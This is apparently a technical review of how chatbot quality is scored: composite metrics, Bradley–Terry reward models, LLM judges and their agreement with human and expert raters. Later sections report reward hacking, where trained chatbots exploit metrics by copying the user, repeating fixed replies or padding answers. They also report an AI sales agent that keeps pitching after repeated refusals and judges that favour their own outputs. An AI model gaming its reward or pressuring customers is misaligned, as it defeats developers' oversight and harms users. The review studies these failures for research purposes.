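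Researchers can train a score without human ratings by making bad conversations on purpose. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* does this with PersonaChat. Its reward is the number of genuine replies minus the number of random ones, so a conversation with eight replies scores between −8 and 8. A network then learns to predict this reward from the text.

Fifteen judges each rated 500 conversations for fluency, engagingness and consistency. The 500 were five versions of each of 100 test conversations, with the second speaker's replies chosen differently in each version. The reward correlated with the judges' average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91 for all three qualities. The reward used no human ratings, so fitting cannot have inflated these correlations.

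The choice of conversations probably did. The table shows the average reward of each version on the full test set of 999 conversations.

| Source of the second speaker's replies | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The person in the original conversation | 7.78 |
| 100 chatbots, each trained on similar conversations | −2.89 |
| A standard neural network | −5.70 |
| A single chatbot | −6.48 |
| Random choice | −7.06 |

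The gap between the human version and the other four accounts for 93% of the variance among these five averages. A high correlation is therefore mainly evidence that people prefer real conversations to ones full of unrelated lines. But the judges ranked the five versions in the same order as the reward did, which is some evidence that the reward can also compare weak chatbots.

It is also unclear whether the 0.90 is for the network's predictions or for the count of genuine replies. The paper's charts show the rewards with random noise added to make the points easier to see, which suggests that the rewards were whole numbers and therefore the counts. Nobody can calculate this count for a chatbot that writes its own replies, because it requires knowing which replies are genuine.

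USR's retrieval networks also learned to tell real lines from random ones. They were tested on chatbot replies and one new human reply per conversation, and the best network's agreement with human ratings was 0.48 and 0.61 on PersonaChat. USR's test used single replies, which are harder to judge than whole conversations, so the easier contrast behind the 0.90 does not explain the whole difference. Still, 0.48 to 0.61 is the better guide to how well this method works when the alternatives are not random.

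### How much comes from combining

USR is the only composite here whose published figures show how much of the gain comes from a better component and how much from combining components. On PersonaChat, USR's retrieval network has a higher correlation with human ratings than METEOR, the best standard metric, by 0.23 or 0.34 depending on the correlation coefficient. Combining that network with USR's language model loses some of this gain. On Topical-Chat, the retrieval network is about as good as METEOR, so any gain from USR comes from combining. In the Alexa Prize, a composite that gave its components equal votes did worse than its best automatic component.

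*FineD-Eval* (2022) argues for combining scores, partly because USL-H and D-score, which each merge several scores, did well compared with DEAM, which uses a single model. The three metrics also differ in their components and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of combining them. The plain average of all the metrics in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* is clearer evidence, because it uses only the existing metrics and has no fitted weights. It beat the best single metric by 0.06 across six datasets, although it combined many more scores than a typical reward does.

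It is harder to estimate how much fitting the weights helps, because none of the open-ended studies compares fitted weights with equal ones on held-out ratings. The USR experiment suggests that better weights would not help much. On Topical-Chat, the same regression weights gave a correlation of 0.97 when applied to human ratings of the five qualities and 0.42 when applied to automatic scores, so most of the error came from measuring the qualities badly.

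Combining metrics added 0.06 for the plain average and at most 0.09 for USR, less than the Baidu reward's lead of 0.18 over knowledge F1. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but combining metrics probably does not explain all of that lead. The coherence network may have been a good metric by itself, or the reward may have benefited from the comparison with a system that had not trained on it.

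## Tests of language-model judges and reward models

The USR experiment suggested that measuring a reply's qualities accurately matters more than choosing the right weights for them. Large language models can detect far more in a conversation than the keyword lists and small networks of 2020, and they have largely replaced hand-built scores. Developers either train a language model on people's choices between replies or prompt one to rate a conversation as a human rater would.

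### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of the next word. Its training data are pairs of replies to the same message, each with a person's choice between the two. Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. If reply A has the score s_A and reply B has the score s_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

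P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

and the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln P(chosen reply over rejected reply)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to how unexpected the choice was, which is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 if they chose A and 0.73 if they chose B.

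If four people compare the replies and three choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the replies' scores is ln 3, or about 1.10, because the predicted chance of someone choosing A is then 0.75. The gap reflects how many people prefer A, not how strongly. If half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the two replies get the same score, as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

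When a reward model is trained on pairs of replies to the same message, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A reply that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a reply to a different message that scores 2, and a test of a reward model should compare replies to the same message.

A reward model learns to score replies from examples of chosen and rejected replies, whereas people select the qualities and weights in a composite reward. Any difference between the chosen and rejected replies, including their length, can therefore affect the reward model's score, and a chatbot trained on that score may exploit this.

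Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of new pairs of replies in which the model gives a higher score to the one a person chose. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs but 25% on benchmarks that offer one good reply and three worse ones, so accuracies from the two formats are not comparable. Many benchmark questions have checkable answers, as in maths, and accuracy on those is weak evidence of how well a model judges small talk.

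Disagreement between people limits accuracy just as it limits correlations. Suppose each person picks the majority's favourite 75% of the time. A perfect model of the majority's taste would then be 75% accurate, while two people would agree with each other only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). As with ratings, a model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still make mistakes. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.50.

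### Judges and rubrics

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. Its prompt contains the conversation, the quality to rate and usually a rubric, which describes what earns each score. Researchers can change what the judge rates by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new training data.

A rubric reward divides the question into smaller ones. The judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets:

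reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight. Suppose a user writes that her dog died last week. Reply A is "I'm so sorry. What was she like?" and reply B is "I'm sorry to hear that. Most dogs live for 10 to 13 years."

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Invites the user to say more | 3 | 1 | 0 |
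| Doesn't lecture | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Like Bao and colleagues' sum of coherence and informativeness, this is a composite reward that adds up separate measurements using hand-chosen weights. It differs only in using a language model to make the measurements. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score. That score is not strictly a composite, since no formula combines the criteria and the judge may not follow the weights in the prompt.

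In a rubric reward, as in other composites, a criterion's influence depends on its standard deviation as well as its weight. If a share p of replies meet a yes-or-no criterion, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For example, if 98% of replies express sympathy (weight 5) and 50% invite the user to say more (weight 3), the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.50. Multiplied by the weights, these become 0.70 and 1.50, so the invitation has about twice as much influence on which reply wins, despite its lower weight.

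Another problem is that one judge usually scores every criterion. If the judge tends to give long replies higher scores on all of them, adding up the scores won't cancel this error.

### How closely judges match human raters

Some of the best recent results come from *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for chatbots that listen and speak in Chinese. Several of its tasks depend on how the user speaks. For example, "You really thought of everything" is a compliment in a happy voice and a complaint in an angry one, so the reply should differ. Other tasks test whether a chatbot makes small talk naturally, or answers in the user's dialect without being told to.

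OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored the text of each reply from 0 to 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For each task, three people rated a sample of replies from five chatbots, using their own rubric and without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers repeated the test with a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B. The table gives each judge's Spearman correlation with the average human rating. The last column is a rough estimate of how well one more human rater would have done, based on how closely the three agreed.

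| Task | Replies | Krippendorff's alpha among people | GPT-4o | Qwen3 | One more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 100 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Small talk | 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Dialect | 500 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

A judge's correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret unless we also know how much people agree with each other. GPT-4o's empathy ratings were about as close to the average human rating as another person's would have been. Its correlation for dialect was only slightly lower, but it matched the average far less well than another person would have, because people almost always agreed about dialect.

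The chatbots also differed widely in quality. Their average human scores for small talk ran from 7 to 61 out of 100, so part of GPT-4o's agreement with people probably comes from telling good chatbots from bad ones. On all three tasks, GPT-4o and the people ranked the same three chatbots at the top in the same order, but they differed on the lower-ranked ones. For small talk, GPT-4o gave two chatbots 29 points each, while people gave one 24 and the other 7. Some of this difference may arise because GPT-4o's averages seem to cover the whole test and the human averages only the sample.

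Results were much worse for simulated therapy. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play therapist and client in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with a background in clinical psychology and two language models used the same rubric to rate 120 of the dialogues from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows Pearson correlations with the experts' ratings.

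| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the counselling method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower figures for GPT-5-Nano, 0.36 for progress and 0.33 for depth. Either way, agreement was modest on those two qualities and close to zero on most of the others. The two newer judges hardly agreed with experts about empathy in therapy, although an older judge had scored empathy in Chinese voice chat about as well as a person.

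### Why the results vary so much

Part of the explanation is that the ratings of the therapy dialogues varied little, as did the fluency ratings in Rashkin and colleagues' study. The experts' average empathy scores for two of the six therapist models were 4.95 and 4.97 out of 5.

Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with human ratings at r over a wide range of dialogues. If researchers then keep only dialogues whose judge scores have u times the original standard deviation, and nothing else changes, the correlation becomes

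r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the true differences between dialogues shrink to half their size, a correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.44, and if they shrink to a quarter, it falls to 0.24. The correlation falls because the judge's errors stay the same size while the differences get smaller.

In *Conversational Education at Scale* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2025), language models played a teacher and a learner working through wikiHow tutorials. To check the judges, two students rated 175 of these conversations, all based on the 25 tutorials with the highest average judge scores. This choice of sample narrowed the range of scores. The judges' scores were bunched near the top for many qualities, while the students' scores were lower and more spread out.

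In StoryMI, the judges' scores for adherence to the counselling method had a near-zero correlation with the experts' scores. This must come largely from errors in the judges' scores, which were high for dialogues from every model, while the experts saw clear differences. Range restriction can't explain the result, because the two experts agreed well on adherence, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.51 across all six qualities. Kappa would not be that high if the dialogues had hardly differed.

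The name of a quality also doesn't reliably predict how well a judge can score it. Judges agreed with people more closely on coherence than on depth in the tutoring conversations, but the therapy study found the opposite. The two studies used different dialogues and rubrics, and coherence may be easier to see in a lesson that follows a tutorial step by step. In both studies, judges agreed with people relatively well on progress and relatively poorly on naturalness.

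In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) built a simulated patient with which medical students can practise for their clinical exams. Six annotators without medical training rated 12 dialogues from 1 to 5, with two annotators per dialogue, and the researchers compared the averages with scores from GPT-4o-mini. Twelve dialogues are too few to establish much about how well the two agree. The intraclass correlation in the table measures the reliability of the human ratings, and the intervals are Fisher intervals.

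| Quality | Intraclass correlation among people | Judge and people, Pearson | 95% interval | Judge and people, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.52 to 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.13 | 0.46 | −0.15 to 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.93 | 0.45 |

The correlation of 0.76 for coherence is statistically significant but hard to believe. If the human ratings were as unreliable as the first column suggests, they were almost pure noise, and a judge could agree with them only by luck. But twelve dialogues are too few to measure reliability well, so people may have agreed more than the table indicates. Spearman's coefficient for coherence is much lower than Pearson's, which suggests that one or two extreme dialogues produced most of the correlation. The annotators also had trouble with the simpler question of whether a dialogue came from a recording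 or a language model, and were right in only 14 of 24 attempts.

The same judge did better with more precise questions. Each exam has a checklist of things the student should do, such as asking about allergies, and the judge marked each item as done or not done. On 67 recorded practice exams, its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.33 with those of the human examiners, who were also students. For exams with a patient to interview and no documents to analyse, the correlation was 0.82. The overall correlation may be lower because a judge that reads only the transcript can miss what a student does with an X-ray image, but Bonzi and colleagues don't test this explanation or state how many exams the 0.82 is based on.

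Two careful raters should agree on whether a student asked about allergies, which is a matter of fact, but they may disagree on whether a conversation sounds natural, because that depends on what each rater expects. A low correlation between a language-model judge and human ratings on a vague question may therefore come from the judge, the raters or the question, and a larger sample alone won't show which.

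### When experts disagree with each other

When people disagree, researchers often test whether a judge agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, as Zhang and Traum did with their 40 replies. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to mental health support. GPT-5 Chat played 20 patients, each of whom talked to three therapist models. Four psychologists and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored the 60 conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical competence, professional conduct and the relationship with the patient. Each conversation's final score is a composite, the equally weighted average of the five.

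The table gives Kendall's τ for these final scores.

| Psychologist | Average τ with the other three | τ with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Three of the four psychologists agreed more closely with the judge than they did, on average, with their colleagues. The judge had an advantage over them, because its prompt included five of the conversations with the psychologists' average scores.

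Agreement between the psychologists, the standard for the judge, was itself low. The average τ between two psychologists was 0.24, which means they put about 62% of pairs of conversations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In comparisons between therapist models that had talked to the same patient, two psychologists agreed on the better model 61% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with a psychologist 66% of the time. A judge can match this level of agreement and still be a poor guide to any one expert's opinion. Pombal and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the subjectivity of psychological care. If the experts had different but reasonable standards, no single score could agree closely with all of them.

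Judges agree with each other more than this, at least about averages. Replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the judge left 91% of the pairs of therapist models in the same order, and replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro left 86%. The judges may share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right. In StoryMI, both judges put the same four models above the same two, although neither agreed with the experts about empathy.

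A judge may also favour its own replies. When GPT-5 judged the MindEval conversations instead of Claude, GPT-5's rank improved in 72% of them, by 1.58 places on average. Gemini ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had. Meng and colleagues tested for this bias by checking whether GPT-5-Nano scored its own dialogues higher than GLM-5 did. It scored them lower, at 4.45 compared with 4.69. But its scores for two competitors were even further below GLM-5's, and it ranked itself first where GLM-5 had ranked it second, so its lower scores for itself don't rule out some favouritism.

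### Separate criteria or one overall score

A rubric reward is based on the assumption that several narrow judgements, added together, agree with people better than one broad judgement. The French checklist result gives this some support, since the judge did much better on yes-or-no items than on naturalness. But the two kinds of score were tested against different human ratings, so the result doesn't show whether splitting up the question made the difference. None of the studies above had the same judge score the same conversations both ways. A direct test would do that, with the rubric weights fixed in advance, and correlate both scores with people's overall preferences.

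A weighted sum, whatever its weights, also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad one on another, which people may not accept. In TELEVAL, human raters scored empathetic replies on emotional appropriateness and naturalness. If appropriateness was 3 or lower, the combined score could not exceed 3, however natural the reply sounded.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, used a similar rule at a Chinese matchmaking company. Its agents chat with parents to sell them subscriptions for finding their adult child a partner. If the customer refuses three times and the agent keeps selling, the total score can't exceed 2.4 out of 5. The company also requires its AI agent to pass a set of safety tests, whatever its quality score. In one round, a version with a total of 2.99 failed a safety test, so the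 company approved one with 2.91 instead.

### Judge scores and sales

In the matchmaking study, Chen and colleagues also tested a composite score and its parts against whether customers paid, rather than against a rating. They had Claude Opus 4.6 score 60 sales conversations by human agents on seven criteria, from 1 to 5. Customers went on to pay in 25 of them. The researchers included far more sales than a random sample would contain, since only about 0.5% of the company's conversations had led to a confirmed sale. The table shows each criterion's weight in the company's total score and its Spearman correlation with whether the customer paid.

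| Criterion | Weight | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.02 |
| Total score | | 0.27 |

Only the first two correlations remained significant after a correction for testing seven criteria. The outcome has two values, so even a score that separated all the sales from all the failures would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with it.

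The total score correlated less well with sales than either of its two best parts did. The total uses the weights in the table, although the abstract describes it as equally weighted. Equal weights did even worse, with a correlation of 0.23. By the formula for composites, this implies that the seven criteria correlated with each other at roughly 0.66, which is why adding them together helped so little. If the criteria had been uncorrelated with each other but had the same individual correlations with sales, their sum would have correlated with sales at 0.51. The seven questions may have been too similar, or the judge may have formed one general impression and let it affect every answer.

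The gap between 0.37 and 0.27 could be due to chance. With 60 conversations, the 95% intervals are 0.13 to 0.57 and 0.02 to 0.49, and the researchers did not test the difference. The highest result among seven criteria is also likely to be somewhat inflated by chance.

Better weights recovered most of the loss. The researchers had used a pilot study to derive a version that gives pacing 40% of the weight and memory none. This version correlated with progress towards a sale at 0.61 in the pilot, which had only 14 conversations and three sales. Its correlation with sales was 0.35 on the 60 new conversations. Such a drop is usual when fitted weights are applied to new data. The new weights did better than equal ones, but no better than pacing alone.

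The researchers also split the 60 conversations into four groups by date. They fitted weights on three groups and tested them on the fourth, using each group as the test group once. The correlation on the test groups averaged 0.29 with fitted weights and 0.18 with equal weights, and the fitted weights did better in three of the four rounds. This is weak evidence that fitted weights are better, because each test group had only 15 conversations and the correlations varied widely between groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

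The correlation for pacing remained after the researchers controlled for the number of messages in each conversation, so conversation length doesn't explain it. But it doesn't prove that better pacing sells more subscriptions either, because customers who already want to buy seldom refuse, which makes the agent's timing look good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a randomised trial.

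The paper's argument about memory is weaker. It attributes the near-zero correlation between memory scores and sales to the rubric rather than the judge, arguing that remembering what the customer said doesn't affect sales. But no human raters checked the judge's memory scores, so the judge may have measured memory badly.

The pilot also compared the human agents with the company's AI agent. The judge gave ten AI conversations a slightly higher average total than five human ones (2.62 compared with 2.47), although none of the AI conversations led to a sale. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed sales. Pacing was the criterion on which the AI agent did much worse, scoring 1.60 compared with 2.40. In six of its ten conversations, it kept selling after at least three refusals.

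Scoring single replies did not reveal that the AI agent made one sales pitch after another, perhaps because each pitch was reasonable on its own. At 50 points in successful human conversations, the researchers had the AI agent write the next reply and compared it with the human agent's. The AI agent's reply won 19 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12.

A sale is easier to verify than a rating, but it may not be what the customer would have wanted. Half of the successful human conversations the researchers examined showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. A score designed to predict sales would still count these conversations as successes.

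## What happens when a score becomes the training target

Most of the correlations so far come from conversations in which no chatbot had been trained to maximise the score. Once a chatbot is trained to do this, kinds of reply that were too rare to affect the correlation can become common if they score highly, whether or not people like them.

### Choosing the best of many replies

Suppose a metric's scores for a chatbot's replies correlate at 0.60 with the replies' quality, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chatbot writes several candidate replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score. On average, the quality of that reply is 0.60 times its score. With ten candidates, the highest score averages 1.54, so the average quality is 0.92. Adding candidates always raises the average quality, but it also widens the gap between quality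 and score.

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 just repeats the user's message. The metric gives these copies a score of 5, but their quality is −3.

| Candidates | Quality without copies | Score with copies | Quality with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.74 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 4.35 | −1.18 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

The copies would be hard to detect in an ordinary test of the metric. They lower its correlation with quality only from 0.60 to 0.58, and a study of 300 replies has a 74% chance of containing none. But a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one copy, and a copy gets the highest score whenever one is present.

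Reinforcement learning can optimize the score more strongly than this because each round makes high-scoring replies more common, and the next round starts from the updated chatbot.

### Selection from a short list

Choosing among a few finished replies optimizes only weakly for a metric, and it can work well. In *PICK*, Wilie, Xu and colleagues (2023) had two small language models, GPT-2 and T5, generate ten candidates for each reply on Wizard of Wikipedia, then selected the candidate with the highest sum of knowledge F1 and a relevance score. The relevance score came from the parts of FED that assess whether a reply is appropriate, understandable and fluent. Crowdworkers rated 100 replies from each version from 1 to 4.

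| Replies | Knowledge F1 | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, most probable candidate | 64.5% | 2.26 | 1.48 |
| GPT-2, highest-scoring candidate | 78.2% | 2.49 | 1.86 |
| T5, most probable candidate | 82.7% | 2.51 | 1.87 |
| T5, highest-scoring candidate | 84.8% | 2.56 | 2.01 |
| Written by people | – | 2.64 | 2.09 |

Selection improved both ratings for both models, and every gain except T5's small one in faithfulness was statistically significant. The human-written replies still had the best ratings, although Shuster and colleagues measured a knowledge F1 of only about 36% for human replies in this dataset. A reply evidently does not need a knowledge F1 above 80% to be good.

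When the same program had 50 candidates, Wilie and colleagues found cases in which it passed over a better reply for one that shared more words with the background text. They do not report how often this happened, and nobody rated the 50-candidate version as a whole. They had also picked their two scores by comparing combinations on four overlap measures, including knowledge F1. The crowdworkers did not rate engagingness, which correlated negatively with knowledge F1 across Shuster and colleagues' nine systems.

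### The same metric for selection and for training

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, used one metric both to evaluate chatbots and as a training target. Five chatbots trained on Twitter conversations each talked to a copy of itself, and crowdworkers rated the resulting 5,000 replies from 1 to 5. A network called AutoJudge learned to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated at 0.57 with human ratings of new conversations, and at 0.54 for chatbots whose ratings it had not trained on. The ratings of two crowdworkers typically correlated at only 0.40.

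When used for selection, AutoJudge picked one reply at every turn from those proposed by the five chatbots. People rated the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. The improvement is small, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

Reinforcement learning used AutoJudge's prediction as the reward. The total reward rose from 21.7 to 37.4 over 80 rounds, but the dialogues often became incoherent or useless. AutoJudge tended to give high scores to empty replies, repeated replies and a single answer used for everything.

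Deriu and Cieliebak think the main reason is that the crowdworkers had never rated such replies, because the five finished chatbots did not produce them. When AutoJudge was used for selection, it chose only among replies from those chatbots, so none differed much from its training data, whereas a chatbot in training can produce any text. The researchers added artificial bad replies to AutoJudge's training data, but this lowered its correlation with human ratings to 0.50 and did not improve the reinforcement learning.

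### Rewards chosen by upvotes

Another way to build a reward is to identify which features of a conversation are associated with user satisfaction. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 exchanges with users, who could vote each reply up or down. The researchers calculated about 30 measures for every reply and kept eight that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, which had predicted ratings well in the Alexa Prize, was not one of the eight.

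In the composite reward, two measures of similarity to the user's message and two measures of avoiding repetition each had a weight of 0.15. The user's laughter, the user's positive mood, the chatbot's positive mood and the chatbot's questions each had a weight of 0.10. The researchers chose these weights after trying three sets and chatting with the resulting chatbots.

Their chatbots learned from the recorded exchanges alone, without holding new conversations during training. To keep the language realistic, the best versions also paid a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. For each word, they maximised

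reward ÷ 2 + ln p(word) − ln π(word)

where p is the probability that the original chatbot would give the word at that point and π is the probability that the new one gives it. If the original gives a word a probability of 0.05 and the new chatbot gives it 0.50, choosing that word costs ln 10, or 2.3 points. The average cost over everything the new chatbot writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one model has moved from another.

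Eighty crowdworkers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five 7-point scales. The last column of the table shows how much laughter and positive mood each chatbot drew from the crowdworkers.

| Chatbot | Quality | Diversity | Total of five scales | Users' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reward | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Reward, no penalty | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
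| Reward and penalty, version 1 | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Reward and penalty, version 2 | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

Training with the penalty made users laugh more and sound happier, as intended. Yet users rated both this chatbot and the one trained without a penalty below the original. The version without a penalty exploited the reward for questions by asking only questions, in sentences as long as the program allowed.

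The biggest loss was in diversity. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more than the original did, even though avoiding repetition made up 30% of the reward's weight. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the limited data led the chatbots to stick to a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

They also trained eight chatbots on one signal each, using the same method as version 2. All eight had higher total ratings than version 2, from 12.05 for the chatbot's own positive mood to 15.48 for avoiding repetition. The composite did better against single signals when the researchers started from a better chatbot. It scored 14.67 and beat six of eight, though some of the signals were different from those in the first experiment. In both experiments, the original chatbot had a higher average than every trained one.

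An upvote is a human judgement, so these measures did agree with people to some extent. But that agreement was found in replies from existing chatbots, which laughed, asked questions and repeated themselves at their usual rates. The researchers could not infer from it how people would judge a chatbot that had learned to raise all eight measures at once.

### Training a chatbot to fool the metrics

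In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for replies that learned metrics overrate. They trained Blenderbot, then a strong chatbot, to maximise one metric at a time. They repeated each experiment ten times and examined the highest-scoring run.

The chatbot usually ended up giving the same reply to every message, copying the conversation back, or filling a fixed template with words from it. When the previous speaker had been talking about a business meeting, one metric, MAUDE, gave almost full marks to the reply "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?"

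The table shows results on PersonaChat. The correlations are Spearman coefficients with crowdworkers' ratings of 800 ordinary replies, some written by people. The last column is the score for copying the conversation, which the researchers tried separately.

| Metric | Correlation with people | Score of human replies | Score after training | Score of copied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval network | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
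| USR, language model | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| USR, composite | 0.59 | 7.51 | 7.54 | 8.93 |
| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| BlenderLM | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.0001 |

A metric could correlate well with human ratings and still give high scores to bad replies. The scores from USR's retrieval network agreed best with human ratings, but the network gave one fixed sentence about loving music a higher average score than it gave the human replies. ATT, whose scores did not agree with human ratings at all on this dataset, gave a high score to a string of numbers, asterisks and swear words.

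Copied text scored higher than human replies on USR's composite score on all three datasets, by 9.43 to 7.90 on DailyDialog and 9.62 to 7.61 on EmpatheticDialogues. Combining USR's two parts could not remove this weakness, because both give copied text high scores. The composite had seemed harder to exploit than its parts because the chatbot trained on it did not take full advantage of the weakness. Its replies scored only slightly above human ones on PersonaChat and below them on the other two datasets.

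These experiments show how bad the results can get, not what usually happens. The method has no penalty for moving far from the original chatbot's behavior. A developer who saw a chatbot give the same answer to everything would also stop the training, though less obvious exploits are harder to catch.

### A language-model judge as the reward

A more recent experiment had the same problem with a prompted judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. The judge compared each prediction with what the person actually said.

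The researchers first checked four possible reward criteria against human annotations of 50 samples. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with the annotations at 0.34 on whether the two lines had the same intention and 0.35 on style, so they dropped both criteria. They kept similarity of meaning and completeness of information, which had correlations above 0.5, and added the two scores to make a reward between 0 and 2.

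With 50 samples, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.68, and a correlation of 0.35 has one of 0.08 to 0.57, so the ranking of the criteria is uncertain. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers replaced it with Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model whose scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. The paper does not report Qwen's correlation with human ratings. If Qwen's correlation with Claude and Claude's correlation with human ratings are both 0.5, Qwen's correlation with human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

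Training raised the reward steadily, to about 1.4 for a model that answered directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. The predictions became long and overly polite, repeated earlier lines, included needless questions and offered several alternative replies in brackets. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

They compared this with training on the real lines themselves. In the simplest version, the model learns to give each real line a high probability. In the version with reasoning, it maximises

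average over z of ln p(y | x, z)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the person's real line and z is the reasoning that the model writes first. The reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the real line more probable. In the table, a log-probability closer to zero means better prediction. For the last column, two annotators compared 100 predictions from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which.

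| Training | Log-probability of real lines | Comparisons won against real lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The models trained on the judge's reward lost every comparison, whereas the untrained model won more than a third. The last model's predictions were about as good as the real lines, since a 50% win rate would mean annotators had no preference. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much with 100 samples.

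A model cannot raise the log-probability by writing something odd, because this score depends on the person's line, not the model's own. Training on recorded lines works well even though overlap with a recorded line is a poor metric, because in training no single line has to represent all good answers. The model has to allow for many possible replies to give all of the about 76,000 training examples a reasonable probability.

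This objective teaches a model to talk like the people in its data, which is right for a simulator. It does not help a developer who wants a chatbot to be more patient or better informed than those people.

### How quality changes as optimisation continues

Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quantified this effect for reward models. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's replies against each proxy. Because the gold model defined true quality in this setup, they could measure it as often as they liked.

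With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was close to

gain = d × (α − βd) for choosing the best of n replies

gain = d × (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

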